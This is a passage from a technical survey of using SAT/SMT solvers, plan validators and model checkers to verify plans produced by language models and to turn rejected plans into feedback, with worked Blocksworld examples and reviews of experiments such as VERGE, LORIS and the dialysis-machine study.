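The plan then fixes all the action variables, setting the twelve chosen actions to true at their steps and the other 852 variables, which are easy to forget, to false. Some encodings let several actions share a step, which helps when the solver has to find a plan by itself. If such an encoding set only the twelve chosen actions and had no rule against clashes, the solver could add six more actions and accept the flawed plan. It would unstack b2 during step 1 and put it down during step 2, then later move b5 onto b3 and off again, after which b3 would count as clear.

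A checker can be unsound even when its solver is sound, because the encoder can introduce errors. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) addresses this by proving an encoding correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### How the solver reaches the contradiction

A SAT solver works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. With explanatory frame axioms, BW-rand-6 and the flawed plan come to 8,356 clauses. Whenever all the alternatives in a clause but one are false, the solver makes the remaining one true. This process, unit propagation, is enough to refute the plan:

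1. The starting state makes table(b2)₀ false.
2. Only put-down b2 could make it true at step 1, and the plan has no such action there, so table(b2)₁ is false. The same reasoning applies at steps 2, 3 and 4.
3. The plan makes pick-up(b2)₅ true, and the precondition then requires table(b2)₄ to be true, but it is false.

The solver returns unsat without guessing any variable's value. Eleven clauses are contradictory on their own, so they form an unsat core: one from the starting state, four frame axioms, four that exclude put-down b2, one for step 5 and one for its precondition.

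If the preconditions are ignored, the twelve actions produce all three goal facts, with both b2 and b5 on top of b3, so a check of the final state alone would pass this plan. Steps 6 and 10 are also invalid because b3 never becomes clear, and the solver may find either of those contradictions first. An unsat verdict doesn't identify the earliest fault, so producing useful feedback takes more work.

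The model's second plan, which unstacks b2 instead, makes the formula satisfiable. Propagation then determines all 637 fact variables, which together describe the state of the blocks after every step.

### Asking whether the plan can succeed or whether it can fail

The formula so far is I ∧ R ∧ A ∧ G, where I is the starting state, R the rules, A the plan and G the goal. It is satisfiable if and only if the plan can succeed. This is the right test for BW-rand-6 because the starting state is known and each action's effects are certain, so the plan has only one possible run and works if that run reaches the goal.

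Now suppose nobody knows whether b5 is on the table or on b4. The model's second plan begins by unstacking b4, which is impossible with b5 on top of it. But the solver can choose the starting state, so it puts b5 on the table, finds a successful run and returns sat. *Improvements to SAT-Based Conformant Planning* (Castellini, Giunchiglia and Tacchella, 2014) calls such a plan possible. It reserves the term valid for a plan that can always be carried out and always ends in a goal state, whatever the starting state and the outcomes of its actions. To establish validity, the checker has to test whether the plan can fail and accept it only if it cannot.

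The obvious formula for this, I ∧ R ∧ A ∧ ¬G, can accept an invalid plan because R permits only runs in which every precondition holds. With b5 on b4 there is no such run, and with b5 on the table the run reaches the goal, so the solver returns unsat and the plan passes. Even the flawed twelve-step plan would pass, because it has no legal run at all.

Castellini and colleagues avoid this with an extra variable, Z, which becomes true when a step can't be carried out. A plan is valid if every run ends with G true and Z false. When the actions have certain effects, a simpler version also works. Remove the preconditions from R, call the result R′, and ask for a run that breaks a precondition or misses the goal:

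I ∧ R′ ∧ A ∧ (¬P₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬P₁₂ ∨ ¬G)

Pₜ stands for the preconditions of the plan's action at step t. If the solver returns sat, the assignment it finds is a counterexample, giving a starting state and the run that follows from it. The first unmet precondition in that run is a real failure, since every earlier step was legal.

The same issue arises with numbers known only within a range. Suppose a delivery has three legs of 20 to 30 minutes each and must arrive within 80 minutes. We encode the legs' durations for an SMT solver as variables d₁, d₂ and d₃, each between 20 and 30.

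| Question | Added constraint | Verdict | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the plan succeed? | d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≤ 80 | sat | 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 |
| Can the plan fail? | d₁ + d₂ + d₃ > 80 | sat | 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 |

Checking only the first question would let through a plan that can arrive ten minutes late. For the second question, the solver returns an example of a late arrival, though not necessarily the latest one, since 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 would also satisfy the constraint. With a deadline of 90 minutes, the solver would return unsat for the second question and the plan would pass.

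### Plans that depend on information not yet available

Some plans have to branch on facts learned only while they run. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans for language models that operate software tools, such as an airline's booking system. One example plan looks up a reservation and works out how long ago the customer booked. If the booking is at most 24 hours old, the plan cancels it, and otherwise it refuses. The check happens before the lookup, so it has to cover every result the lookup could return.

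The verifier builds up a formula Σ that describes what is known at each stage of the plan. After a tool call, Σ gains whatever the tool's contract guarantees about its output. On a branch it gains the condition for taking that branch, and where branches meet again, "or" joins their formulas. Before each call, the verifier checks

Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

where g is the condition for taking the current branch and P is the tool's precondition. It also checks that every stage is reachable and that the plan always has a branch it can take.

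To check rules about the order of calls, the encoding includes a numbered log of calls that is used only in the proof. Before anyone cancels a reservation, this airline requires a check that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights on it. Wherever the plan can end, every cancellation in the log must therefore follow a check of the same reservation that returned true. The example plan never makes that check, so Dafny, the program verifier that He and colleagues use, rejects the plan before any tool runs. The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts state, and it covers only plans without loops.

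### Choosing a checker

For the twelve-step blocks plan, the formula does no more than a short simulation would, and the validator VAL would find the same fault at step 5. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used VAL to check the plans from 1,200 language-model runs and to report the first failing step and its unmet preconditions. One of the paper's domains assigns traffic to servers with numeric capacities. Numbers alone are therefore no reason to use an SMT solver, because a validator can do the arithmetic when the values are given.

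| Checker | Best suited to | What it returns on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validator, such as VAL | A fixed plan with a known starting state and certain effects | The first failing step and its unmet preconditions |
| SMT solver, such as Z3 | Ranges, unknown starting facts, and numeric rules that link them | A setting in which the plan fails, if the query asks for one |
| Model checker, such as NuSMV | Rules about order over time in systems that can run in many ways or never stop | A run that breaks the rule |

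An SMT solver is worth its longer running time when some values are not fixed, as in the delivery example. If the plan can run in only one way, the solver has no advantage over a validator.

Rules about order can sometimes be checked without a model checker. *LexiCon* (2025) compiles such rules into the planning problem, so any plan that is valid for the compiled problem also obeys them. It then simulates the plan as usual. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) had models write PDDL, Z3 code and linear temporal logic, but checked all the resulting plans against a reference version in PDDL. It used temporal logic only in domains with simple actions, such as navigating through rooms.

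Model checkers are more useful for rules that apply beyond a single moment or a fixed number of steps. Hall and Eiers give the example of a blood pump that, once stopped, must stay stopped. Their SMT formulas describe only the machine's current state, so they can only approximate this rule. An SMT encoding with time points, like the one for the blocks, can express it, but only up to the last time point in the formula.

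A model checker still needs a careful encoding. In the translation that Ramani and colleagues describe, preconditions are conditions on updating the state, and a formula requires the goal to hold eventually. Taken literally, this means that an impossible action changes nothing and the plan continues. If the goal were only to have b1 on b2, the first eight steps of the flawed blocks plan would pass, because skipping steps 5 and 6 leaves b2 where it was. A plan that reached the goal and then undid it would also pass. An encoding for plan checking should treat an impossible step as a failure and test the goal after the last step.

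### Parsing errors, limited horizons and "unknown"

A checker should report an unreadable plan as a format error rather than reject it as invalid. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues counted the two separately for four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, while only 1.3% of the outputs were malformed. In tests by He and colleagues, when GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, could build on ready-made sub-plans, 65 of its 68 plans passed verification within eight retries. Most of the remaining failures, by contrast, were syntax errors. The plans in these tests were small programs, which are harder to write correctly than a list of actions.

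A lenient parser reduces retries but can change the plan. For example, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a parser that also tries to turn short instructions in ordinary words into formal actions. Executing the parsed actions rather than the model's original text ensures that the plan that runs is the one the checker accepted.

The solver may also be unable to read the formula. In that case the formalization is at fault, and the error message should go to the person or program that wrote it. Hall and Eiers return it to the translating model for up to five attempts.

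Ramani and colleagues label such cases "unknown", which is different from a solver stopping without an answer. These cases made up 34.61% of the total when GPT-4o was the translator. The researchers point out that counting them as valid could make the system look more reliable than it is. A working system should never accept a plan that has no verdict.

A limited horizon matters little when checking a fixed plan, since the formula can cover every step, but when the solver searches for a plan itself, unsat rules out only plans of the length it tried. Castellini and colleagues describe a robot that must cross a grid of 25 squares without knowing which of two pairs of squares is blocked. A five-step plan might work, but the shortest valid plan has seven steps. A search that stopped at six steps should therefore report that it found no valid plan of up to six steps, not that none exists. Bounded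 model checking has the same limitation because it looks for violations only within a set number of steps, which must be at least the plan's length to check the whole plan.

The blocks encoding uses only true/false variables, so a solver returns "unknown" for it only if it runs out of time or memory. A solver is more likely to return "unknown" for the Z3 code that Jha and colleagues print, because that code states its frame rules for all integers x, and statements about infinitely many values are a common cause of this result. There are only six blocks, so writing out the six cases avoids the problem.

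The same code has a flaw that is easy to copy. It tests whether the verdict is sat, and otherwise prints "No solution found", which treats unsat and "unknown" alike. When the query asks whether the plan can succeed, this may reject a good plan and give the model a false reason to change it. When the query asks whether the plan can fail, the same shortcut would accept a plan merely because the solver gave up. Each verdict needs its own response:

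| Verdict | Can the plan succeed? | Can the plan fail? |
|---|---|---|
| sat | Accept, if only one run is possible | Reject, and keep the setting as a counterexample |
| unsat | Reject | Accept, if the rules and starting state don't contradict each other |
| unknown | Don't accept | Don't accept |

If the solver returns "unknown", the system can allow more time, simplify the formula or try another solver. It has no reason to tell the model that the plan is wrong, because the result doesn't show that. He et al. have a fallback for plans that can't be fully verified. Their system proceeds with the plan that passed the most checks and tells the model carrying it out which rules the plan has not been proved to follow. A monitor then tests each tool call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. By the time the monitor blocks a call, earlier steps may have made irreversible changes.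 For tasks with that risk, He et al. also offer a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans.

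## Turning a rejected plan into feedback for the model

When a checker rejects a plan, the next prompt can contain anything from the bare verdict to a concrete state in which the plan fails. The table lists seven forms of feedback, roughly from least to most informative. The examples use the flawed twelve-step plan for the six-block problem. That plan first fails at a step that picks up b2, because b2 is on b3 at that point.

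| Feedback | How the checker produces it | What the prompt could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | It passes on the verdict | The plan is invalid |
| First failing step | It simulates the plan until a precondition fails | Step 5, pick-up b2, needs b2 on the table |
| Invalid prefix | It finds the shortest opening part that can't be carried out | No correct plan starts with these five steps |
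| All errors | It carries on past each failing step | Steps 5, 6 and 10 have unmet preconditions |
| Unsat core | It finds a subset of constraints that contradict one another | b2 starts on b3, nothing puts it on the table before step 5, and pick-up needs it there |
| Correction set | It finds steps whose removal lets the others work | Keep the other ten steps and replace steps 5 and 6 |
| Violating state | It finds a run in which the plan fails | Just before step 5, b2 is on b3, the other blocks are on the table and the hand is empty |

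### Failing steps and prefixes

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, find a plan's first failing step by simulating its actions in order until one isn't possible in the current state. A solver can find the same step by looking for the smallest k at which the starting state, the rules and the first k steps are unsatisfiable together. Adding steps never makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so a binary search over k needs at most four queries for a twelve-step plan.

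The message to the model can be very short. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used a template that gives the step number, the action and the unmet precondition. The precondition is worth including because a model that saw only the action and the time could overlook why the action failed. For example, *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) prints a sample report from the validator VAL in which the "Plan Repair Advice" identifies an unsatisfied precondition for stacking a on b at time 3. The plan had not picked up a before trying to stack it.

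A checker can also list the actions that would have been possible at that point. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) gives an example from a text adventure game, where a plan tries to open a chest that is already open. The most detailed feedback in the paper names the failed command and lists twelve commands the game would accept instead. In the paper's experiments, this list accounted for most of the improvement. In the blocks plan, only five of the 72 actions are possible before step 5: picking up b1, b4, b5 or b6, and unstacking b2 from b3. These include the action the plan needs.

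Kumar and Cohen also use such lists to help with later problems. If a model's first illegal move in a maze is from cell (3,4), they add a line to the prompt showing that only north and south are possible from there. They collect these lines over a set of training problems, and the model then plans with the finished prompt and no checker.

Jha and colleagues gave the model the invalid prefix, steps 1 to 5, without explaining why it was invalid. A model could avoid that prefix and still make the same mistake, for example by picking up b5, putting it down again and then repeating the same five steps.

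### Listing every error

To list every error, a checker has to continue after an impossible step, but the domain model doesn't define what state follows one. Kumar and Cohen stop at the first failure for this reason, and treat later errors as consequences of it. The list depends on how the checker continues:

| After an impossible step | Failing steps | Unmet goals |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | 5, 6, 10, 11 and 12 | b5 on b3; b6 on b4 |
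| Apply its effects anyway | 5, 6 and 10 | None |

Both lists overstate the plan's faults. If steps 5 and 6 become "unstack b2 b3" and "put-down b2", every other step works as written and the plan reaches the goal. A full list is more useful when a plan has several unrelated faults, because the model can fix them in one round.

### Unsat cores

The system labels each constraint before it calls the solver, so that the solver can return an unsat core as a list of labels. Most of the eleven clauses in the core for the blocks plan express the same condition at successive moments, so a program can condense them into the single sentence in the first table.

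We can compare the logical strength of these forms of feedback by counting the twelve-step sequences each one excludes. With 72 possible actions at every step, there are 72¹², or about 2 × 10²², sequences.

| Feedback | Sequences excluded | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | 1 | 1 in 2 × 10²² |
| Five-step prefix | 72⁷, about 10¹³ | 1 in 1.9 billion |
| Core for step 5 | 71⁴ × 72⁷, about 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 76 |
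| The same core applied to every step | About 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1 in 7 |

The last row covers every plan that picks up b2 before setting it down. The solver's core concerns only step 5, but the same argument holds at any step, so the program that writes the feedback can state it as a general rule. These counts don't measure how much the feedback helps, because most of the excluded sequences are nonsense that no model would generate.

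A core is minimal if removing any one of its constraints makes the rest satisfiable. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, computes a minimal core by deletion, removing one constraint at a time and using the solver to check whether the rest are still unsatisfiable. If they are, the constraint stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. This takes one solver call per constraint. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses deletion as a fallback when the solver can't return a core itself.

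The result can depend on the order of deletion. Suppose we hold the starting state and the rules fixed, leave out the goal, and allow the solver to replace any deleted step with any single action. Deleting from the last step to the first leaves steps 3 and 5. They conflict because unstacking b1 at step 3 requires moving b4 first, and step 4 must then be used on b1, so there is no time to put b2 down before step 5. Deleting from the first step to the last leaves steps 6, 8 and 10, which conflict because stacking b2 on b3 and then b1 on b2 leaves no time to clear b3 for b5.

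Both cores are minimal, but the second doesn't include the step where the plan first fails. A system can avoid this by first cutting the plan to its shortest invalid prefix, since every core of that prefix must include the failing step. With either core, the feedback must also give the facts and rules involved to explain the conflict.

Sarkar uses cores to repair specifications rather than plans. In one example, a model had to formalize a work schedule for six people over five days, and its first formalization was unsatisfiable. The core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on how much each of the six people could work. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text did, and it used the core to correct this error.

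Sarkar's prompt lists the core and offers two options. The model can correct a constraint that misstates the problem, or leave the constraints unchanged if they are right and the problem has no solution. The second option matters because a bare "unsatisfiable" can lead a model to drop a correct constraint. One task was to colour four mutually connected points with three colours, which is impossible. After a bare rejection, the model weakened the rule that connected points must have different colours and returned a colouring in which two of them had the same colour. When the feedback identified that rule as the conflict, the model kept it, and the system correctly reported that no solution exists.

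### Correction sets in VERGE

A core lists statements that conflict, while a correction set lists statements to remove so that the rest are consistent. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around correction sets that checks answers to reasoning questions. In one question, every guest at a party drinks wine or beer, guests who drink wine eat cheese, and nobody who eats cheese likes fish. Alan is a guest who likes fish. The model answered that Alan drinks wine.

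The model's claim that Alan drinks wine contradicts four premises taken together: the rule about wine and cheese, the rule about cheese and fish, the fact that Alan likes fish, and the fact that he is a guest. (The core in the paper omits the fact that he is a guest, although the cheese rule covers only guests.) The model has to accept the premises, so the correction set contains only its claim. After this feedback, the model answered that Alan drinks beer.

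VERGE arrives at such feedback in several steps:

1. A language model answers the question and splits its answer into claims that can each be true or false independently. Each claim must make sense alone, so "he" becomes "Felix".
2. A router sorts the claims. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver, while claims that are vague, probabilistic or based on common sense go to a panel of language models. "The score was 110 points" goes to the solver, but "The team gave 110% effort" goes to the panel.
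3. The model formalizes each solver claim three times, and the solver checks which versions are equivalent. If at least two of the three are, VERGE uses that version. Otherwise the claim goes to the panel.
4. The solver tests each claim against the premises, and then tests the surviving claims together. Claims judged by the panel enter this joint test only as true/false placeholders, so the solver doesn't examine what they mean.
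5. If the claims conflict, VERGE starts from the premises and adds the claims one by one, beginning with those it is most confident about. Any claim that would cause a contradiction goes into the correction set.
6. The next prompt contains the core and the claims to revise. It tells the model to correct its reasoning without weakening the premises.

Step 5 needs one solver call per claim, so 20 claims take 20 calls, while trying every subset would take more than a million. Singh and colleagues call the result an approximation because the model may have to give up three claims when two would be enough. The rejected set is still minimal in the usual sense, since restoring any claim in it would bring back a contradiction, but checking the claims in another order might give a smaller set.

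With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.7% over single-pass answers across their benchmarks once the loop has converged. This figure includes any benefit the model would have had from several attempts without a solver. In a separate comparison, they report an average gain of 9.3 points over self-refinement, where a model revises its answers without formal checks.

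With at most three rounds, VERGE did best on five of six benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, it scored 30.5%, compared with 14.2% when the model reasoned step by step in one pass. The exception was ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic problems, where VERGE scored 89.9% and a system that translates the whole problem into one program scored 98.4%. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote valid solver code about 30% of the time, so most of the feedback it received was about syntax.

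### The corrected blocks plan

VERGE's method also works on the blocks plan if each step is treated as a claim and the starting state, rules and goal are fixed. Steps 1 to 4 are compatible with a twelve-step solution. Step 5 isn't, and neither is step 6, because putting b2 back on b3 leaves too few steps to reach the goal. Steps 7 to 12 are all compatible with the first four, so the correction set is steps 5 and 6, and both have to be replaced.

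The second plan in Jha and colleagues' example replaces the same two steps and reorders the later ones:

| Steps | Actions | Stacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | b4 on b1 on b6; b2 on b3 |
| 1–2 | unstack b4 b1; put-down b4 | b1 on b6; b2 on b3 |
| 3–4 | unstack b1 b6; put-down b1 | b2 on b3 |
| 5–6 | unstack b2 b3; put-down b2 | None |
| 7–8 | pick-up b5; stack b5 b3 | b5 on b3 |
| 9–10 | pick-up b6; stack b6 b4 | b5 on b3; b6 on b4 |
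| 11–12 | pick-up b1; stack b1 b2 | b5 on b3; b6 on b4; b1 on b2 |

Each block is clear when the plan lifts it or stacks another block on it. At the end, the hand is empty, blocks b2, b3 and b4 are on the table, and all three parts of the goal hold.

### Concrete violating states

When a plan can run in only one way, the violating state is the state before the failing step. The violating state is more informative when values can vary. For the three-leg delivery, the model could be told that the plan misses its deadline if every leg takes 30 minutes.

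Hall and Eiers get such states from the query that checks answers about their dialysis machine. A second check identifies the requirements the answer violates, and the next prompt includes both those requirements and the state. In their experiments, adding the state led to many more successful repairs than giving the requirements alone.

### How feedback can mislead the model

Solvers don't guarantee that a core is minimal. A core for the blocks plan might include clauses about b4 that the solver used in its search but that aren't needed for the contradiction, and the model might then change steps that were fine. Applying the deletion procedure to all 8,356 clauses would take thousands of solver calls, so it's better to get a core from the solver first and reduce that.

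A counterexample can also be unreadable. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Verus, a tool that proves Rust programs correct. For a short program that finds the largest number in a list, Verus produced a 7,083-line solver query. Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. In the log, a list entry had become `Poly!val!31` with an arbitrary large value, and the list had 1,681 entries, most of them undetermined.

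They have a language model write a much smaller query that uses the program's own variable names and, for example, a list of only two entries. The resulting counterexample is easy to read, since both entries are −1 and the supposed maximum is 0. The model may get the small query wrong, so the system checks some of these counterexamples by putting the values back into the program and running Verus. This check covers only errors in loop invariants, which are conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop. A planning system can avoid most of the problem by recording what each solver variable means, so it can report "b2 is on the table after step 4" instead of a variable number.

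Some feedback reveals the answer. Suppose the rules require an alarm when a dialysis patient has received more than 400 mL during a bolus, and the model answers that the alarm stays off at 500 mL. Any state the solver returns obeys the rules, so it shows the alarm on, and the model can copy that value. This is fine in a working system, but in an experiment, researchers can't tell whether the model understood its mistake. Sarkar avoids using a reference answer by computing the core only from constraints the model wrote itself.

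A correction set can reveal even more. If the solver fills in steps 5 and 6 of the blocks plan itself, its only option is to unstack b2 from b3 and put it down. The system could then return the finished plan without asking the model again. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner for robot tasks that makes simple repairs of this kind automatically. If an object is too far away for the robot to grasp, the planner adds a step to move closer. The language model receives feedback only when no such repair is available.

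Fixing one step can also cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose the model changes only step 5 of the blocks plan, to "unstack b2 b3". Step 6 then puts b2 back on b3, and the plan fails at step 10, which is supposed to put b5 on b3. By then b1 is on b2, so if the model adds steps to clear b3, it first has to take b1 off b2, which undoes a part of the goal that the plan had already achieved.

One of VERGE's examples has the same problem. Three houses stand in a row, with the blue one immediately to the right of the red one and the green one somewhere to the left of the blue one. The model answered red, blue, green, but the correct order is green, red, blue, so all three positions were wrong. VERGE labelled the positions of red and blue as possible and returned only the feedback that green must be to the left of blue. Moving only the green house would put it in the first position, which the red house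 already occupies. The solver code shown doesn't include the rule that two houses can't share a position, which would explain why VERGE missed the other two errors. The model still found the right order because it applied that rule in its own reasoning.

Repairs can make a plan worse, so the planner in *GAVEL* keeps the best candidate found so far. It ranks plans first by whether every step can be carried out, then by whether they reach the goal, and then by safety and cost. It also records the plans it has considered and stops a series of automatic repairs if one leads back to an earlier plan.

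## Whether the content of the feedback matters

A core or a counterexample takes more work to produce than the verdict "invalid" and makes the next prompt longer. It is worth using only if the model does better with it than with a bare rejection, or with resampling, where the system repeats the original question and keeps the first answer the checker accepts. Experimental results conflict on whether it does. With GPT-4 in 2024, most of the gain seemed to come from having a sound checker at all, whereas results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026 depended heavily on the content of the checker's feedback.

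### GPT-4 with a sound checker

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains: the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with meaningless names for the actions and facts.

GPT-4 either answered once or worked in a loop of up to 15 rounds. In one version of the loop, it checked its own answers and wrote the criticism. In three others, a sound checker did both (VAL for the two blocks domains), and each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts with feedback on them. The feedback was a bare rejection, the first error or every error. Resampling kept the checker but used the same prompt every time. Another control had no checker and took the most common of 15 answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

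| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Own checker | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, bare rejection | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors | n/a | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound checker, 15 resamples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound checker, 25 resamples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
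| No checker, most common of 15 | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came mostly from a sound checker and enough guesses, and that the content of the criticism mattered little. Results in three of the four domains support this conclusion. In those three, scores for the different levels of feedback are within four points of one another, and resampling 25 times scored higher than any of them.

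Blocksworld doesn't fit this conclusion. First-error feedback reached 87%, compared with 60% for bare rejection and 68% for 15 resamples, and these gaps are too large to be chance. With 25 resamples the rate was still only 72%, so the first-error loop solved at least 15 problems that resampling missed. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, found a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems with bare rejection and 43 of 50 with either kind of detailed feedback. A difference of six problems could be chance, and that study also concluded that detail had little effect.

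Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version of Blocksworld with the same logic, so a first-error message rules out exactly the same plans in both. Yet compared with bare rejection, the message added 27 points in Blocksworld and none in Mystery Blocksworld. How much a message rules out therefore doesn't determine how much it helps. GPT-4 probably knew what to do about a block that isn't on the table, but not about an object that lacks "pain", the kind of precondition Mystery Blocksworld has.

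### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 judged answers correctly.

| Domain | Judgments correct | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

(The Blocksworld row is inconsistent. The error counts behind it are 64 wrong acceptances and 24 wrong rejections in 500 judgments, which would make 82.4% correct.)

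GPT-4's overall accuracy as a checker is misleading. In graph colouring, a checker that rejected everything would have been right 76.4% of the time, more often than GPT-4 was. The success rate on this task fell from 16% to 2% because GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected few correct plans, and self-checking raised the success rate from 40% to 55%. But its approval was still unreliable. The loop continues until the checker accepts a plan, so each wrong plan is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If GPT-4 has an independent 18.6% chance of accepting each wrong plan, the chance that it accepts at least one of 15 is 1 − 0.814¹⁵, or about 95%. In the experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those.

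The model's written criticism was also unreliable. In graph colouring, it cited edges that weren't in the graph. In the Game of 24, the model sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equals 24 and then marked it wrong.

These error rates are for a model from 2023. In tests by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 judged plans correctly in 99.59% of cases. But the question of whether the content of the feedback matters arises even with a perfect checker.

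### Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the dialysis questions

The strongest result in favour of detailed feedback comes from Hall and Eiers, who gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about their dialysis machine. Each question describes a state of the machine and asks which actions are mandatory. For example, if the machine is in its initiation phase with fluid removal enabled and the fluid-removal pump is turning backward, it must go into bypass mode and sound an alarm. The model had to mark every relevant action as true or false. After a rejection, it had up to five more attempts. The four conditions differed only in the feedback the model received.

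| Feedback after a rejection | Correct at first | Rejected answers later repaired | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 12.1% | 55.4% |
| Generic rejection | 53.8% | 10.0% | 58.5% |
| Violated requirements | 46.2% | 59.4% | 80.0% |
| Violated requirements and counterexample | 46.2% | 97.1% | 98.5% |

(The 59.4% doesn't match the rest of its row. Going from 46.2% to 80.0% of 65 questions means repairing 22 of 35 answers, or 62.9%.)

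Hall and Eiers conclude that the counterexample drives the repair, but their design may exaggerate the gap, partly because they ran the model at temperature 0, where its output varies least. Without feedback, each retry repeated the same prompt and mostly got the same answer. The first row is therefore not a fair resampling baseline, which would need a higher temperature. Some randomness remained even at temperature 0. The first attempts used identical prompts in all four conditions, but the number of correct answers ranged from 30 to 35, so a difference of a few questions is weak evidence that one condition works better than another.

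The counterexample also nearly gives away the answer, because it shows every mandatory action being taken. The repair prompt separately lists the values that conflict with the model's previous answer. A short script could succeed by changing those values, and Claude could do the same without understanding why they need to change.

The third condition is better evidence that content matters. The original prompt already contained the relevant requirements, and the feedback only identified which ones the answer had violated, without supplying a correction. This feedback led to 22 repairs, compared with three after a generic rejection.

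Another weakness is that the formal model both produced the feedback and decided which answers were correct. The questions come with expected answers, but Hall and Eiers counted an answer as correct if the solver accepted it. If the formal rules contain a mistake, a counterexample can lead the language model to a wrong answer that is then marked correct. For 21 of the questions, the expected answer is that no action is mandatory. The acceptance rule as printed can't confirm this by itself, since a rule about when an alarm must sound doesn't imply that it must otherwise stay silent.

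### Counterexamples in a search for loop invariants

Program verification uses a similar feedback cycle. To prove a result about a program with a loop, a verifier needs a loop invariant strong enough to imply the result when the loop ends. A language model can propose the invariant, and the verifier can check it.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) built VerIbMC, a system of this kind that uses open-weight models on local machines. It splits each proposal into parts, sorts them into proved, disproved and undecided, and includes all three lists in the next prompt. In one example, a model proposed that y = 0 and that either x = 1 or x + y = 11. The verifier disproved the first part and proved the second, which completed the proof when combined with the conditions already proved.

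Pirzada and colleagues also tried including the verifier's concrete counterexamples in the prompt. They report that this didn't improve performance and often made it worse, especially with smaller models, though they give no figures. They attribute this to counterexamples making the prompt longer without adding anything useful to the list of disproved parts.

This seems to contradict the dialysis experiment, but the counterexamples there contain the correct value for an action the model got wrong. A counterexample for a loop contains numbers for which a formula fails, and the model still has to work out a better formula.

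A comparison of two versions of VerIbMC is closer to a resampling test. The reduced version gives the model no proved conditions to start from and uses the lists only to avoid checking a candidate twice. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the full version solved 342 of 499 problems and the reduced version solved 307. With the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the full version solved 431 and the reduced version solved 428. Two more runs of the full version with GPT-OSS-120B each solved 428, so the full version had no measurable advantage with that model.

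Even the small model's gain wasn't entirely due to feedback. The full version also tries simple invariants before it calls a model, and these solved 75 problems. It also combines proved parts from different proposals. Of the problems that models solved, 65.1% needed only one round and so involved no feedback.

### Feedback on the model's reasoning

A counterexample shows that a proposal is wrong, but not which reasoning error led to it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a system that tries to find that error. When an invariant fails, LORIS prompts the model for a step-by-step proof that the invariant is correct. A separate session translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver checks the implications one at a time.

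In the LORIS example, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass changes a by plus or minus one. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. The model correctly proposed that a stays between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but omitted the condition that j never exceeds m + 1. When told only that the invariants were insufficient, the model replaced a correct invariant with the result it was supposed to prove. LORIS found the faulty step in the model's proof, where the model had inferred j = m + 1 from j > m. Given this feedback, the model added the missing bound and the proof succeeded.

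Li and colleagues compared LORIS with two systems that use counterexamples, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv. They ran each system five times on 460 C programs, limiting every run to 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Model | LORIS | LaM4Inv | Clause2Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.9 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 84.6 | 84.9 |
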